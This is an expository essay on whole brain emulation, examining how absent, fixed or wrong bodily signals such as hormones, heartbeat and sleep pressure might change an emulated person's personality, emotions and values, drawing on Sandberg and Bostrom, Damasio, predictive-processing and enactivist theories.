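# How a missing or imperfectly simulated body could change the personality of an emulated mind

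## What an emulated mind is and which bodily signals it could lose

An emulated mind is a human brain reproduced in software. The proposed method, whole brain emulation (informally "uploading"), starts with a very detailed scan of one person's brain. Engineers would build a computer model from the scan and run it. If the model were accurate enough, it would behave essentially as the original brain did, with the same memories, skills and character.

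Nobody has emulated a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts human work at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press), by one of that report's writers, expects a human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades, but not the next few years. Whether anyone has emulated even a fruit fly's brain is disputed. The startup Eon Systems claims a full emulation in a simulated body, as The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but Mineault (2026), writing about a later wave of fly-brain demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, said that nobody has uploaded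 a fly.

A living brain constantly receives chemicals and nerve signals from its body. An emulated brain would receive only what its programmers supplied, which might be very little.

Much of the interest in emulation depends on preserving the person. Zanichelli and colleagues list, among the motives for the research, a path to AI systems built like human brains, which might be easier to align with human values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a bolder hope that an emulated human could raise its own intelligence and then somehow stop advanced AI from killing everyone. (The post mainly argues against the research, because partial progress would mostly speed up AI.) Both hopes depend on the emulation having human values. An emulation that thought quickly but had become callous or reckless would be a different person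 with the original's memories, and every copy of it would have the same defect. Zanichelli and colleagues state that their report does not address whether personality would survive.

### Emulation, simulation and the inputs to a brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew the distinction between simulation and emulation that the field still uses. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causal processes behind them, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model (software that learns statistical patterns in text) trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent something, whereas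 an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let *x(t)* be the state of the brain at time *t*, *I* its inputs and *O* its outputs:

*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))* and *O(t) = g(x(t))*

A second system simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same series of inputs. It emulates the brain if it also follows the same internal rule *f*, up to a relabelling of the states.

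The condition about inputs is the important one for an emulated person, because everything the body sends is part of *I*. A flawless emulation attached to a poorly simulated body would satisfy the definition but still act unlike the living person, because it would respond correctly to the wrong signals. Brains learn, so each state depends on the one before it, and bad inputs in the first month could still affect behaviour in the tenth year.

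The rule *f* can also be wrong. Neuromodulators, chemicals released inside the brain that change how whole groups of neurons respond, are part of the brain model. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that modelling all their interactions was probably crucial because they affect mood, learning and perception. More than 200 were already known in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues found that models still largely omit neuromodulators. If an emulation came out altered, the cause might therefore be its brain model, its body, or both, and it might not be possible to tell which from its behaviour alone.

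An exact match would not be a sensible test either, because tiny differences can grow in a system as complicated as a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that an emulation stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. Their criterion for an "individual" emulation is looser, requiring only that its activity resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's. An emulation could meet that criterion and still have a changed character, just as a woman on a heavy dose of steroids resembles herself more than anyone else but may be hard for her family to recognise. A stricter criterion further up their scale requires that people who knew the person be unable to tell the emulation's responses from the original's, which is closer to what a family would want.

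### Four channels into the brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's design has a brain emulator, a body simulator that turns the state of a virtual body into signals for the brain, and an environment simulator that models the body's surroundings. They assume that only the brain and some parts of the body need modelling. Theorists have long disputed how much of the body is needed for emotion, but the body's signals are well known and reach the brain through four channels.

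**Hormones** are chemicals that travel in the blood and act on distant organs. The adrenal glands make cortisol, the ovaries and testes make oestradiol and testosterone, and the gut and fat tissue make the appetite hormones ghrelin and leptin. Small fat-soluble molecules such as cortisol pass through the blood-brain barrier, the tight lining of the brain's blood vessels. Larger ones such as leptin need carrier proteins, or act at the few spots where the barrier leaks. In the brain, hormones bind to receptors and change how readily neurons fire or which genes the neurons switch on.

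Hormone levels change at very different speeds. Adrenaline surges within seconds. Cortisol is released in roughly hourly pulses, on top of a daily cycle that peaks around waking. Oestradiol follows the menstrual cycle, and thyroid hormone barely changes from day to day. The brain also helps control these levels. The hypothalamus, a small region at its base, drives glands through the pituitary, and the hormones they release damp its signals in turn. An emulated hypothalamus would still send those signals, so the software would have to simulate the glands' response.

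Simulating the body's chemistry should take little computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it involves 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules, most of which change over seconds or more slowly. It is harder to know what to program. Sandberg told Gizmodo that researchers can map which neurons have receptors for a hormone, but that the "headache" is working out what controls its production.

**Interoception** is how the brain senses the inside of the body: heartbeat, breathing, hunger, a full bladder, core temperature. Pressure sensors in the large arteries fire with every heartbeat, and stretch sensors in the lungs follow every breath. The vagus nerve, which runs from the chest and abdomen to the brainstem, carries many of these signals, and fibres in the spinal cord carry most of the rest. The signals then pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the insula, a fold of cortex.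 The heart's signal changes about once a second and the breath's every few seconds. The stomach's rhythm repeats about three times a minute, and hunger changes over hours.

The senses that Sandberg and Bostrom discuss simulating range from vision to pain and include the lungs' stretch sensors, but not signals from the heart or gut. Sandberg told Gizmodo, however, that butterflies in the stomach signal nervousness to parts of the mind that "didn't get the memo," and that being scared would feel different for an emulation without them.

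**Sleep** differs from the other bodily signals because the brain produces most of it. Two processes control it. Adenosine, a by-product of cells' energy use, builds up in the brain during waking and makes a person tired, and sleep clears it. A clock in the hypothalamus also keeps a cycle of about 24 hours. Light resets this clock through a nerve path from the eyes, and melatonin, a hormone released at night, carries its timing through the blood. During the night, the brain moves between deep and dreaming sleep about every ninety minutes, and its neuromodulators rise and fall with the stages.

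A good brain model should be able to sleep, and Sandberg and Bostrom list slow-wave sleep among the basic activities that a working emulation would show. But software has no metabolism to produce adenosine unless someone programs one in. Without adenosine, an emulation might never feel tired, and its owners might consider that an improvement.

**The outer senses** are the most familiar channel. They include sight, hearing, smell, taste, touch, temperature and pain, as well as balance and proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Except for sight and smell, whose nerves enter the brain higher up, their signals travel along nerves to the brainstem or spinal cord and then to the cortex. The signals change within milliseconds, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that realistic touch may need a thousand or more updates a second.

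They expected some senses to be easier to simulate than others. In 2008, computer graphics already handled vision well and balance looked trivial, but nobody had yet attempted smell or taste in virtual reality. They suspected that pain from simulated inflammation might be "unnecessary verisimilitude". A scan of the brain alone would also leave out the spinal cord, which holds learned patterns of movement. An emulated brain might need months of subjective time to adapt to a generic cord, and its body would be more or less paralysed until then.

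### Absent, stuck and wrong signals

The term "missing body" covers several faults that could have quite different effects. A signal may be absent, stay stuck at one value, or vary in the wrong way.

| Channel | Absent | Stuck at a constant value | Varies wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones | No cortisol at all | Cortisol fixed at its daytime average | Cortisol that peaks at bedtime |
| Interoception | No heartbeat | Sixty beats a minute, in terror and asleep | A heart that races at random |
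| Sleep | Tiredness never builds up | The same mild tiredness at noon and midnight | Sleep at odd hours, or without its usual stages |
| Outer senses | No smell | One unchanging light and temperature | Touch that lags behind sight |

If a hormone is absent, receptors that it has occupied throughout a person's life become empty, and cells that depend on it may stop working normally. A constant level keeps those cells supplied but removes the information that the hormone's rise and fall used to carry. Wrong variation is arguably worse than a constant level in one respect, because it gives false information to a brain that has spent decades learning what signals such as a racing heart usually mean. Rough medical counterparts are a failed gland for the absent hormone, a fixed daily pill for the constant level, and night-shift work for the wrong variation.

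In software, the most likely fault is probably a bodily signal fixed at a constant value. A programmer who needs a figure for blood glucose but has no model of digestion will enter a healthy one. Sandberg told Gizmodo that always having optimal glucose and oxygen might feel different, and he joked about an uploaded person who went back to having a glucose peak after virtual meals because it went better with the simulated alcohol.

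Bodily signals would also vary at the wrong rate if the brain and body models ran at different speeds. If the brain model ran ten times faster than real time while the body model ran in real time, a heart beating sixty times a minute would seem to the emulated person to beat six times a minute, and the daily cortisol cycle would seem to take ten days.

### Adequate and convincing bodies

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two standards for a simulated body. An adequate body supplies enough information, of the right kind, for the emulation to function and act. A convincing body feels nearly or wholly indistinguishable from the original. They expected early emulations to need only an adequate body, so they concluded that the body would not be a major bottleneck. The mechanics support this conclusion, since by 2008 an ordinary workstation could run a model with 200 rigid bones and more than 300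 degrees of freedom. For a realistic response to hunger and eating, they proposed simple hormone models.

They made the same distinction for the virtual world around the body, and there they did consider the person's welfare. They wrote that convincing surroundings might be necessary only if the long-term mental well-being of emulated humans was at stake. They thought that a human might adapt to merely adequate surroundings but would probably find them confining.

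Neither the standard of an adequate body nor that of a convincing one mentions personality. An adequate body need not preserve it, since a person can walk, talk and do a job with a flat mood. A convincing body could also fail to preserve it because, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, most of the body's chemical signals act below awareness, and people notice them only when they turn into something like hunger or thirst. How a body feels is therefore a poor test of whether its hormones are right. A person could find the new body perfect in every movement and sensation while a constant level of cortisol slowly altered how she handled stress. To detect the change, someone would have to measure her after emulation and also before the scan, since the scanning methods now in use destroy the brain they map.

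### Measuring personality, emotion and values

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience, and neuroticism, whose opposite is emotional stability. In a questionnaire, people rate how well short statements such as "I worry a lot" describe them, and the score for each trait is the average over a set of statements. In informant reports, people who know the person well rate the same statements. An emulation would need both kinds of report. It would answer with whatever judgement it now had, and if it had grown indifferent, it might not care enough to notice the change. Informants might see changes that weren't there, because they would know they were rating an upload.

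Measuring emotion regulation, the processes that start, strengthen, dampen and end emotions, requires tasks as well as questionnaires. In a typical task, volunteers look at upsetting pictures and either let themselves react or try to think about the scene differently. They rate how they feel while instruments record their heart rate and sweating. These instruments would be nearly useless for an emulation, because its heart rate would come from the body simulator and the readings would reflect the programmers' assumptions.

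Values, meaning what a person cares about and puts first when choosing, are harder to measure. Researchers can present people with moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. They can also use surveys such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's, in which people rate the importance of values such as security, achievement and benevolence, and then rank the values by those ratings. Both methods record what people say. A person's survey answers could stay the same while she became less patient with actual people, and in an emulation meant to hold power, the loss of patience would matter more.

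All of these measures can record a temporary state, such as the irritability almost anyone feels after a bad night's sleep, as a trait, which is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. Researchers usually separate the two by measuring repeatedly over months. With an emulation, they could also repair the suspect signal and see whether the old scores came back. If nobody repaired the signal, the distinction would blur. An emulation that could never sleep properly would be in a state that never ended, and the people who dealt with it would have no practical reason to distinguish that state from its personality.

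### How much people change anyway

Living people change too, so a changed score means little without something to compare it with. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, a study of college students that used both self-reports and reports from others, distinguishes two common measures of change. Mean-level change is the movement of a group's average. Rank-order change is whether individuals keep their places relative to one another, expressed as a correlation between early and late scores, where 1 means that everybody kept their place.

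*Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn, Schwaba and Zheng, 2022) pooled longitudinal studies and found that the total average change in personality over the lifespan was slightly smaller than earlier estimates. The exception was emotional stability, which rose consistently and by more than previous work had found. Measures of narrow personality facets and maladaptive traits were less stable than measures of broad traits.

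*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) compared how much personality traits and other aspects of life change, using eight panel studies of 166,971 people in four countries. The Big Five changed about as much as life satisfaction, self-rated health, income and self-esteem, and often more. Yet 887 Americans surveyed by the researchers rated personality as changing less between the ages of 15 and 90 than nearly everything else they were asked about. This bias would affect any informant report about an emulation, since a family that expects no change from a living relative will be quick to blame the software for changes in the emulation.

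The medical students in *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* became much more agreeable over six years (by 0.72 standard deviations) and somewhat less neurotic (0.29) and less conscientious (0.25), while their extraversion and openness hardly changed. Their rank-order correlations averaged 0.56. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for up to 12 years and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.80, with small average declines in all five traits. Conscientiousness fell in both groups, although an older meta-analysis of 92 studies had found that it rises through midlife. The usual direction of change therefore seems to depend on the group, so an emulation would need to be compared with people like its original.

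An emulation is one person, and average changes don't show how much one person is likely to change. That can be estimated from the correlation *r* between scores at two times. If the scores have the same spread both times, individual changes vary around the average change with a standard deviation √(2(1 − *r*)) times that of the scores. This is roughly 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations for Atherton and colleagues' range of correlations, and about 0.9 for the medical students. Some of this variation is measurement error, but an emulated person who scored half a standard deviation higher on neuroticism ten subjective years after the scan would still be well within the range of change seen in people with ordinary bodies. If the same shift appeared in the first fortnight and was still there months later, it would be a reason to check the body simulator.

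An emulation could also change less than the person would have. Emotional stability normally rises with age, so if a 25-year-old's emulation gave exactly the same answers to a personality questionnaire at a subjective 60, it would have missed a change she would probably have gone through in her own body.

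## Theories of how the body shapes emotion and values

Whether a poorly simulated body could change an emulated person's character depends on what a body contributes to emotion. Theorists have argued about this since the 1880s, when the psychologist William James proposed that people feel afraid because they tremble, not the other way round.

Four positions matter most for emulation. The neurologist Antonio Damasio holds that bodily reactions steer people's choices. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett hold that an emotion is the brain's best explanation of signals from the body. Enactivist philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that a mind needs a living body that acts in a world. Some advocates of brain preservation hold that the brain alone stores a person's character and the rest of the body affects only passing states such as mood.

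### Damasio's somatic markers

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes an intelligent man who had been healthy until a disease destroyed one part of his brain. The man kept his knowledge, memory, attention and language, and could still calculate and solve abstract problems. But he repeatedly made bad decisions in daily life, and he no longer experienced feelings as other people do. Damasio saw the same combination in many patients over two decades and concluded that feeling is part of how people reason.

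A somatic marker is a bodily reaction that has become associated with a kind of outcome. Suppose a woman lost her savings in a friend's restaurant, and her stomach tightened and her palms sweated when she found out. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, learned to link that kind of deal with that bodily state. When another friend suggests a joint venture years later, the same region triggers the old reaction, her brain registers the change in her body, and the idea feels bad before she has looked at the figures. She may reject it at once or check the figures with unusual care. Pleasant reactions draw people towards an option in the same way.

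In a 1996 paper, Damasio wrote that a somatic marker can work openly, as when someone consciously labels an option dangerous, or covertly, by biasing the choice. The 2000 review *Emotion, decision making and the orbitofrontal cortex* traces marker signals to the processes that regulate the body, including those people experience as emotions. A simulated body that could blush and tremble but had no working hormones might therefore supply only some of the markers.

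A brain emulation would contain the learned link between a situation and the body's reaction to it, because that link is in the prefrontal cortex, but the reaction happens in the body. If the simulated body had no stomach that could tighten and no skin that could sweat, the reaction could not occur. The emulated person might then resemble Damasio's patients, who sometimes understand the consequences of an action but don't act on that understanding.

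Damasio's theory also allows the brain to produce feelings without a change in the body, which makes this prediction less bleak. He proposed that the brain regions that map the body can adopt the pattern they would have if the stomach had tightened, even though it hasn't. He called this an "as if" loop. He doubted that the resulting feelings are quite like those that come from a real bodily change, and he thought that people develop the loop only after their bodies have repeatedly produced the reaction.

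The emulation of a fifty-year-old would have decades of these shortcuts. She could still dread risky investments, since her body had taught her brain that response long before the scan. But she would also face situations that no human body has ever reacted to, such as a proposal to copy her or pause her for a year. If Damasio is right, an emulation with a poorly simulated body should keep its old preferences fairly well but have trouble forming sound new ones. Tests of familiar choices soon after the scan could miss the problem.

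Damasio also discussed the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment. In the version that opens Cosmelli and Thompson's *Embodiment or Envatment?*, surgeons remove a person's brain and keep it alive in a tank, and a supercomputer stimulates its nerves exactly as the body used to. The usual conclusion is that the person would not notice any difference. Damasio thought that such a brain would not have a normal mind, because it could no longer change a body and then sense the changes, which he saw as the basis of feeling alive. He accepted that someone might imitate the body's signals at the cut nerves, but said that this would amount to building a substitute body and would confirm that a normal mind needs bodily input. He also doubted that the imitation would be good enough.

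The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro objected that if the inputs are exactly the same, nothing explains why the mind would be abnormal, and if they cannot be the same, the thought experiment is impossible. *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (Thompson and Cosmelli, 2011) defends Damasio by pointing out that most of a brain's inputs result from its own activity. For example, a frightened brain speeds up the heart and then senses the faster heartbeat. To supply the right inputs, the computer would have to predict what the brain was about to do, and a brain is too unpredictable for that.

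Their reply rules out playing a recording of bodily signals to an emulation, even a perfect recording of the person's own heart, because the recorded heart would not speed up when the emulation was frightened. It doesn't rule out a body simulator that responds to the brain as it runs. An exact match doesn't seem necessary either, since Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion allows for the original's normal range of variation. Damasio's position therefore implies that emulation depends on how good the simulated body is.

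### The Iowa Gambling Task

Much of the experimental support for somatic markers comes from a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks and try to make money. Two decks pay more per card but carry penalties that outweigh the winnings over time. The other two pay less per card but make a profit. Healthy players usually start with the high-paying decks and gradually move to the profitable ones, while people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tend to keep returning to the losing decks.

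In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), Damasio's group measured sweating, through the electrical conductance of the skin, in 7 patients with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy people. Both the patients and the healthy players reacted after they won or lost money. After a number of draws, the healthy players also began to sweat before they chose a card, but none of the patients did. In his book, Damasio suggested that this covert bodily reaction might come before any conscious theory of the game and guide players towards one.

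In 2004 the psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland tested that suggestion by questioning players in much more detail as the game went on. Players who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better, so they did not need an unconscious hint from the body. This weakens the claim that markers work covertly in the game. It weakens Damasio's claim that feelings help people act on what they know less, because he reports that patients play badly even when they know which decks are bad.

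In a critical review, Dunn and colleagues (2006) pointed out that the theory's support rests heavily on this one task. Like Maia and McClelland, they noted that players can work out the pattern of rewards and penalties consciously. They also argued that the sweating can be interpreted in more than one way, and that there was little evidence that feedback from the body causes people to play well. They concluded that the theory was elegant but needed more evidence.

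The gambling task is also hard to apply to emulation because the patients had damaged brains and intact bodies, whereas an emulation would, if all went well, have an intact brain and a damaged or missing body. The patients' results show what happens when the brain can no longer set off the bodily reaction in advance, not what happens when the brain sets it off and no body responds. Evidence on the second case has to come from people with intact brains who have lost bodily sensation, and it is considerably more reassuring than the gambling results.

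### Emotion as the brain's explanation of bodily signals

A newer group of theories starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its inputs. In the general framework, known as predictive processing, an animal's brain compares its predictions with incoming signals and reduces any mismatch by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026, *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*). In Seth's version, described in the Nautilus article *What's So Hard About Understanding Consciousness?*, perception is a "controlled hallucination" governed by the brain's predictions, and consciousness is closely tied to the inside of the living body.

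Interoceptive inference applies this to signals from inside the body. The brain detects a fast heartbeat and shallow breathing and has to work out what caused them. If a person hears footsteps behind them on a dark street, the best explanation is danger, and they feel fear. At the end of a race, the best explanation for the same signals is effort, and the person may feel triumph. Barrett gives a large role to concepts people learn from their culture, so two people with the same churning stomach may feel different emotions because they have learned to categorize the sensation differently.

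Damasio's markers attach a bodily feeling to an option. In interoceptive inference, the bodily signal is one piece of evidence, which the brain combines with the situation and with past experience. How much the signal counts depends on how reliable the brain takes it to be, and researchers call this adjustment precision weighting. For a single quantity, the usual formula is a weighted average:

*estimate = (wₑ × expected value + wₛ × signal) / (wₑ + wₛ)*

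Here *wₑ* is the weight on the expectation and *wₛ* is the weight on the signal. Each weight is the inverse of its source's variance, so a noisier source counts for less. The following numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the brain computes heart rate in quite this way.

| Situation | Expected beats a minute | Signal | Weights (expectation : signal) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
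| Working signal | 70 | 100 | 1 : 1 | 85 |
| No signal, and the brain gives the channel no weight | 70 | none | 1 : 0 | 70 |
| Dead channel that reads zero and is still trusted | 70 | 0 | 1 : 1 | 35 |
| Dead channel that the brain mostly distrusts | 70 | 0 | 9 : 1 | 63 |
| Signal stuck at 60 during a fright | 120 | 60 | 1 : 1 | 90 |

Without a signal from the body, the brain has only its expectation. The estimate of 70 beats per minute is reasonable, but no heartbeat signal can correct it. If the woman on the dark street expects her heart to be pounding, she will keep sensing it as pounding until something else changes her mind, so her emotions would depend more on how she interprets a situation and less on how her body responds to it. Her estimate would also be less certain. If the expectation and the signal each have a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute, combining them reduces the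 standard deviation to about 7, and without the signal it stays at 10.

A false signal pulls the estimate away from a sensible value. A heart rate of 35 would make many people faint, and a brain that estimated this rate would need an explanation, such as serious illness. If the brain then used each estimate as its next expectation, the estimate would halve at every step, to 17.5 and then 8.75. The stuck signal does milder harm by cutting the estimate during a fright from 120 to 90, so the woman might feel calmer than she should in real danger.

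On this theory, engineers who can't simulate a heart would do less damage by making the brain ignore signals from the heart than by setting those signals to zero. This might be difficult in practice, because when the pressure sensors in the arteries stop firing, the next neuron receives no input whether the heart has stopped or was never simulated. To make the brain ignore the missing signals, engineers would have to change the weights in the brain model, which means editing the person, or wait for the brain to learn to discount them. Nobody knows how long that learning would take.

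Predictions can run for a while without feedback. Pezzulo and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 109 neurons in the head and nerve cord of a roundworm that researchers had held still. The worm's neurons kept cycling through distinct patterns that corresponded to moving forward, reversing and turning. This supports the idea that a scanned nervous system would keep its expectations. It is weak evidence about emotion, and the worm still had a living body that supplied its chemistry.

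Pezzulo and colleagues also describe how a brain's spontaneous activity gradually comes to match the regularities of the animal's surroundings. For an emulation, those surroundings would include the body simulator. After a year with a simulated heart that always beat sixty times a minute, the woman's brain might come to expect that rate, and an ordinary racing pulse would then alarm her. A false signal could also change whom she trusts. If her heart raced at random while she was talking to her brother, her brain might interpret the racing as unease about him. If this happened once, the unease would pass. If it happened often enough, she could learn to avoid him, and she would keep avoiding him after someone had fixed the heart.

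This route from a bad signal to a changed relationship is speculative, although each step follows from the theory. The first step, from a false heartbeat to a changed emotion, is the easiest to test, and researchers have done so by altering people's sense of their own heartbeat.

### The enactive view

Thompson and Cosmelli ask what someone would have to build to keep a brain working in a vat. The vat would need pumps and a way to keep oxygen, glucose and many other substances within narrow limits. Its blood supply would have to respond to each region of the brain, since active neurons need more blood within seconds. The brain itself generates the activity that creates these demands, so no outside controller could set the supply in advance. The equipment that replaces the senses would have to respond to every eye movement. The finished system would regulate itself, and the brain would use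 it to act on its surroundings. Thompson and Cosmelli call this a body and conclude that nobody can compare a working brain that has a body with one that doesn't.

From this they argue that consciousness is something a whole organism does. They compare a brain without a body to a stomach without a body, which might go through all the same internal states but would not be digesting anything.

Their opponents hold that the body only causes experience and that the brain constitutes it. On this view, the right pattern of brain activity would be enough for the experience to occur, whatever caused that activity. The philosopher Jesse Prinz adds that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity varies with the content and timing of experience, and that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that such findings come from people who are already awake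 and aware, and so can't explain why a creature is conscious at all. They argue that the explanation probably involves structures deep in the brain that regulate the body.

However, an emulation would include those structures. Their dense connections to the body show that something must be at the other end, but not that it must be alive.

Some of the vat argument also does not apply to a brain that is software. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, note that an emulation needs no oxygen or nutrients. Programmers might still want to simulate the effects of blood flow, but the emulation would not die if they got it wrong. The argument's point about feedback, that the body's signals must respond to the brain, still applies.

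It is less clear whether a simulated body could satisfy an enactivist. Thompson and Cosmelli define a body by how it is organised and say it need not be made of the same material as ours. But they also say the brain in the vat would need real sensors and limbs, "synthetic, not virtual". On that wording, an emulation that controlled a robot might qualify, but one that lived in a virtual house might not. They leave open whether a brain could have some kind of consciousness if its inputs did not fully match its old ones.

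The strict enactivists' argument concerns consciousness and has no direct consequence for personality. If they are right, an emulation would have no experiences and, in one sense, no values, since nothing would matter to it. It could still keep its promises, lose its temper and fill in questionnaires exactly as the original would. Its behaviour would be predictable to people who planned to rely on its judgement, but a person who had hoped to survive by uploading would be dead. Whether the body causes emotion or is part of it makes little difference to behaviour, because on either account removing the body takes away something that emotion normally depends on.

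The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, thinks that embodiment is not a deep obstacle to emulation. He argues that people who can already copy a whole brain should find it comparatively easy to add equivalents of sensory input and movement, along with some objects to interact with. This is persuasive for limbs and eyes, but his list leaves out blood chemistry, the part that most worries people who study mood.

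Mandelbaum sees a more serious problem in the copying itself. A belief seems to be defined by the role it plays in a person's thinking, so a system with the same organisation should have the same beliefs. He is much less certain that this is true of conscious experience and motivation. If he is right, an emulation could keep a woman's belief that cruelty is wrong but lose some of her reluctance to be cruel. A better simulated body would not help, because the cause would be in the brain model.

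Linssen and Lemmens come closer to the enactive view, concluding that uploading would change a person's embodiment but could not abolish it. They point out that maps of the body and its surroundings appear both in the first brain areas to receive sensory signals and in frontal areas involved in complex thought. Even abstract language draws on the body, as when people say that stock prices are "going up". They infer that an uploaded person would still need a body, though not necessarily a human one. But a woman who learned what "up" means as a toddler will not forget it if she loses her legs. The maps and metaphors are in the brain, and the scan would copy them. The evidence shows that a human mind needs a body to develop, but it is much less clear that an adult mind needs one to remain itself.

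### The brain-centred view

Andrew McKenzie, who works on preserving brains after death in the hope that future technology could revive the person, defends the brain-centred view in *Embodied Brain*. He thinks a revived person would need a body, but that it could be a replacement, just as people need legs to walk but can replace them. He thinks the original brain is the only part that can't be replaced without massive effects on memory and core personality.

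His argument depends on the distinction between states and traits, which he traces back to Cicero, who distinguished being irascible from being angry. Hormones and signals from the gut change states. People whose thyroid fails often become depressed or forgetful, and they say they feel like themselves again when they take replacement hormone. Surgeons replace hearts, livers and kidneys without any clear effect on long-term memory or character. Brain damage, by contrast, often changes people, although the brain can be surprisingly robust. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe seizures, and the team that reported one series of such cases was "awed" by how much of the child's memory, personality and sense of humour remained.

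Most of these examples involve replacement, so the patients still have a working kidney or enough thyroid hormone. They show that a person can do well with a body that differs from the original, which is good news for anyone who expects to get a generic simulated one. They don't show that a person can do well with no thyroid hormone, and the untreated patients suggest the opposite.

McKenzie considers the harder case of a man born with mildly excessive insulin. The man may become irritable whenever he goes too long without eating, and his friends may think of him as an irritable person. A revived body with a normal pancreas would remove the irritability. McKenzie guesses that the man would welcome the change, much as he would welcome a drug with the same effect, and would not feel that he had become someone else. McKenzie concedes that a lifelong state is hard to distinguish from a personality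 trait, and suggests that the key question may be whether the state can be easily reversed.

Reversibility is a sensible test for an emulation, but testing too early favours the brain-centred view. An emulation that had been irritable for a week might recover fully when someone corrected its blood sugar. After ten years of irritability, it would also have quarrelled with people, given up on projects and formed habits, and its brain would store these like any other experience. On McKenzie's own account, lasting traits are in the brain. A bodily state that lasts long enough will change the brain, so the distinction between states and traits can't guarantee that a state will stay harmless.

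He also considers the objection that, although people can lose any one sense or organ and remain themselves, nobody has lost all of them at once and had them replaced. He answers that the brain's maps of the senses follow a known order, so engineers could connect new inputs to the right places. The brain could then adapt, as it does after surgeons reroute a nerve. This addresses the wiring, but not how a person would feel during the months of adaptation or whether she would have the same temperament afterward.

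McKenzie acknowledges that much of his evidence consists of people saying that they still feel like themselves, and that they have good reasons to want this to be true. He would prefer behavioural measurements or reports from people who know the patient, but says that such data are hard to find. He bases his conclusions mainly on his prior confidence that the brain produces the mind, which the data he has seen have not reduced. Others start from a different view of the self. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist whom the McGovern Institute quotes in *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, said, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts." Her view is about what counts as surviving, so no measurement of her personality could refute it.

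### What the arguments imply for values

Zanichelli and colleagues present both sides in their 2025 report without choosing between them. They ask whether an emulation needs a body at all and, if so, whether a generic one is enough or the body must copy the original's physical and chemical characteristics.

One argument for giving an emulation a body is that people are harmed when they lose sensation or movement. A brain that deteriorated for lack of input would presumably lose its values along with much else, but any body that kept it active might prevent that. The argument therefore supports some kind of body but gives no reason to copy the original's.

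Learning a motor skill adjusts the brain and spinal cord to the length and weight of a person's own limbs, so the skill may be useless with a different arm. For most people this would be an inconvenience. A concert pianist, though, might lose the activity she had organised her life around, and her priorities could change as a result, as they might after a hand injury. It would still be odd to say that the new arm had erased her old values, since they would have caused her grief at the loss.

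The argument most relevant to values concerns the body's chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues report the suggestion that an emulation might need a precise copy of the person's internal chemistry to keep her baseline temperament and drives. Drives affect people's priorities. A woman who is never hungry, cold or tired has less reason to care about security, and she might grow impatient with people who still have those needs. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *EA's brain-over-body bias and the embodied value problem*, goes further and treats the body's organs and cells as having implicit values of their own, which evolved and which people working on aligning AI with human values tend to overlook. An emulation would have lost most of these. But an organ has values only in the sense that it has a biological function, and a person who no longer needs a liver can still care about her children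 as much as before.

Ordinary life suggests that considered values don't depend closely on the drive of the moment. People who have just eaten still think famine is terrible, though they may give less to a food bank than they would have on an empty stomach. A faulty body seems most likely to cause this kind of change, in which stated values stay the same but the effort or patience a person puts into them shifts. If hunger never came back, years of smaller donations might eventually change the stated value too, since people tend to bring their principles into line with their habits.

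Zanichelli and colleagues present the opposing argument that long-term memories and traits are in the brain's structure, that people survive the loss or replacement of limbs and organs, and that an emulated brain could adapt to an adequate body. They draw partly on McKenzie, so the same limits apply. But a brain flexible enough to adapt to a new body could also change in temperament, and the argument does not explain why it would learn to use new arms without changing in character.

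Some researchers hope that better simulation tools will let them settle by experiment how the body shapes the mind, and they name several programs that model muscles, joints and contact between objects. Those tools could test the argument about motor skills, but not the one about temperament, which needs models of glands and blood chemistry.

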